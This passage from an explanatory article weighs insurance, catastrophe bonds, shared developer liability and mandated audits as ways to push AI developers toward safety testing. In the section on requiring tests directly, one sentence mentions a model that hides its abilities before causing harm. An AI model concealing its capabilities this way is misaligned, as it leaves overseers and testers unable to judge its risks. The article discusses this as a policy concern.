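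Governments support vaccines and nuclear power partly because both provide clear public benefits. Tran doubts that the same argument justifies using public money to cover the risks of private AI companies. Supporters would answer that AI also benefits the public, but a company that keeps the profits from a model has a weak claim to free insurance against its worst failures.

China's government treats insurance mainly as a way to speed up the use of new technology. In March 2026, four state bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and dedicated risk reserves, according to CSIS. Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7% for insurance overall. Nothing in CSIS's account suggests that the guidelines require companies to test their systems, so the policy may widen cover much more than testing.

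### Bonds and shared liability

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers lack by buying catastrophe bonds. They pay up front and earn a high rate of interest, but if the disaster named in the bond happens, the insurer keeps their money to pay claims. Because the full amount is available from the start, these bonds are reliable but expensive. Trout and colleagues estimate that they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

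Such bonds would spread the cost of a disaster, and some researchers hope that their price would also reveal what investors think of AI risk. But investors know much less about a model than its developer does, so someone would still have to test the model before investors could price the bond sensibly.

Shared residual liability would make developers cover damages that another developer could not pay, even without a mutual. If a developer caused $30 billion of damage and could pay only $10 billion, four other developers might have to pay $5 billion each. Weil supports this because victims would be more likely to be compensated and each developer would care how safely its competitors worked. It would also burden careful companies, which may have no way to inspect a competitor's model or stop its release. Developers would need access to one another's models before the threat of a $5 billion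 bill could lead to better tests.

### Why not just require the tests?

Each of these schemes needs a government to decide who must take part and how much they must pay. That government could instead order the tests directly. The FRONTIER Act would do something close to this for the largest developers, and Illinois and New York already require some developers to get outside audits. A direct rule can require tests that an insurer has no financial reason to demand. These include tests for failures that never lead to a claim, such as a model that hides its abilities but hasn't yet hurt anyone, and tests for disasters so large that no insurer could pay for them.

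CSIS answers that laws are often too slow. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s, but the main laws it passed covered only parts of the problem, which left insurers to set the standards in practice. Most of those insurers relied on questionnaires, however, which weakens the argument. CSIS also acknowledges that insurers don't answer to voters and don't have to consider the public interest beyond their own claims.

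Trout argues that insurers and regulators can help each other. The threat of regulation gives an industry a reason to take private rules seriously, and insurers can try out a safety measure before governments require it. Insurers themselves lobbied for the airbag requirement. He accepts that relying on insurers might stop governments from building their own expertise in AI, and says the problem needs more study.

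The best argument for involving insurers is that someone has to judge whether a required test was any good. A developer can obey the law by hiring a lenient tester, and an official may not notice. An insurer that stands to lose $2 billion has a reason to check the test closely, at least for disasters it could afford to cover. A law could therefore require the test and let the insurer choose the tester.
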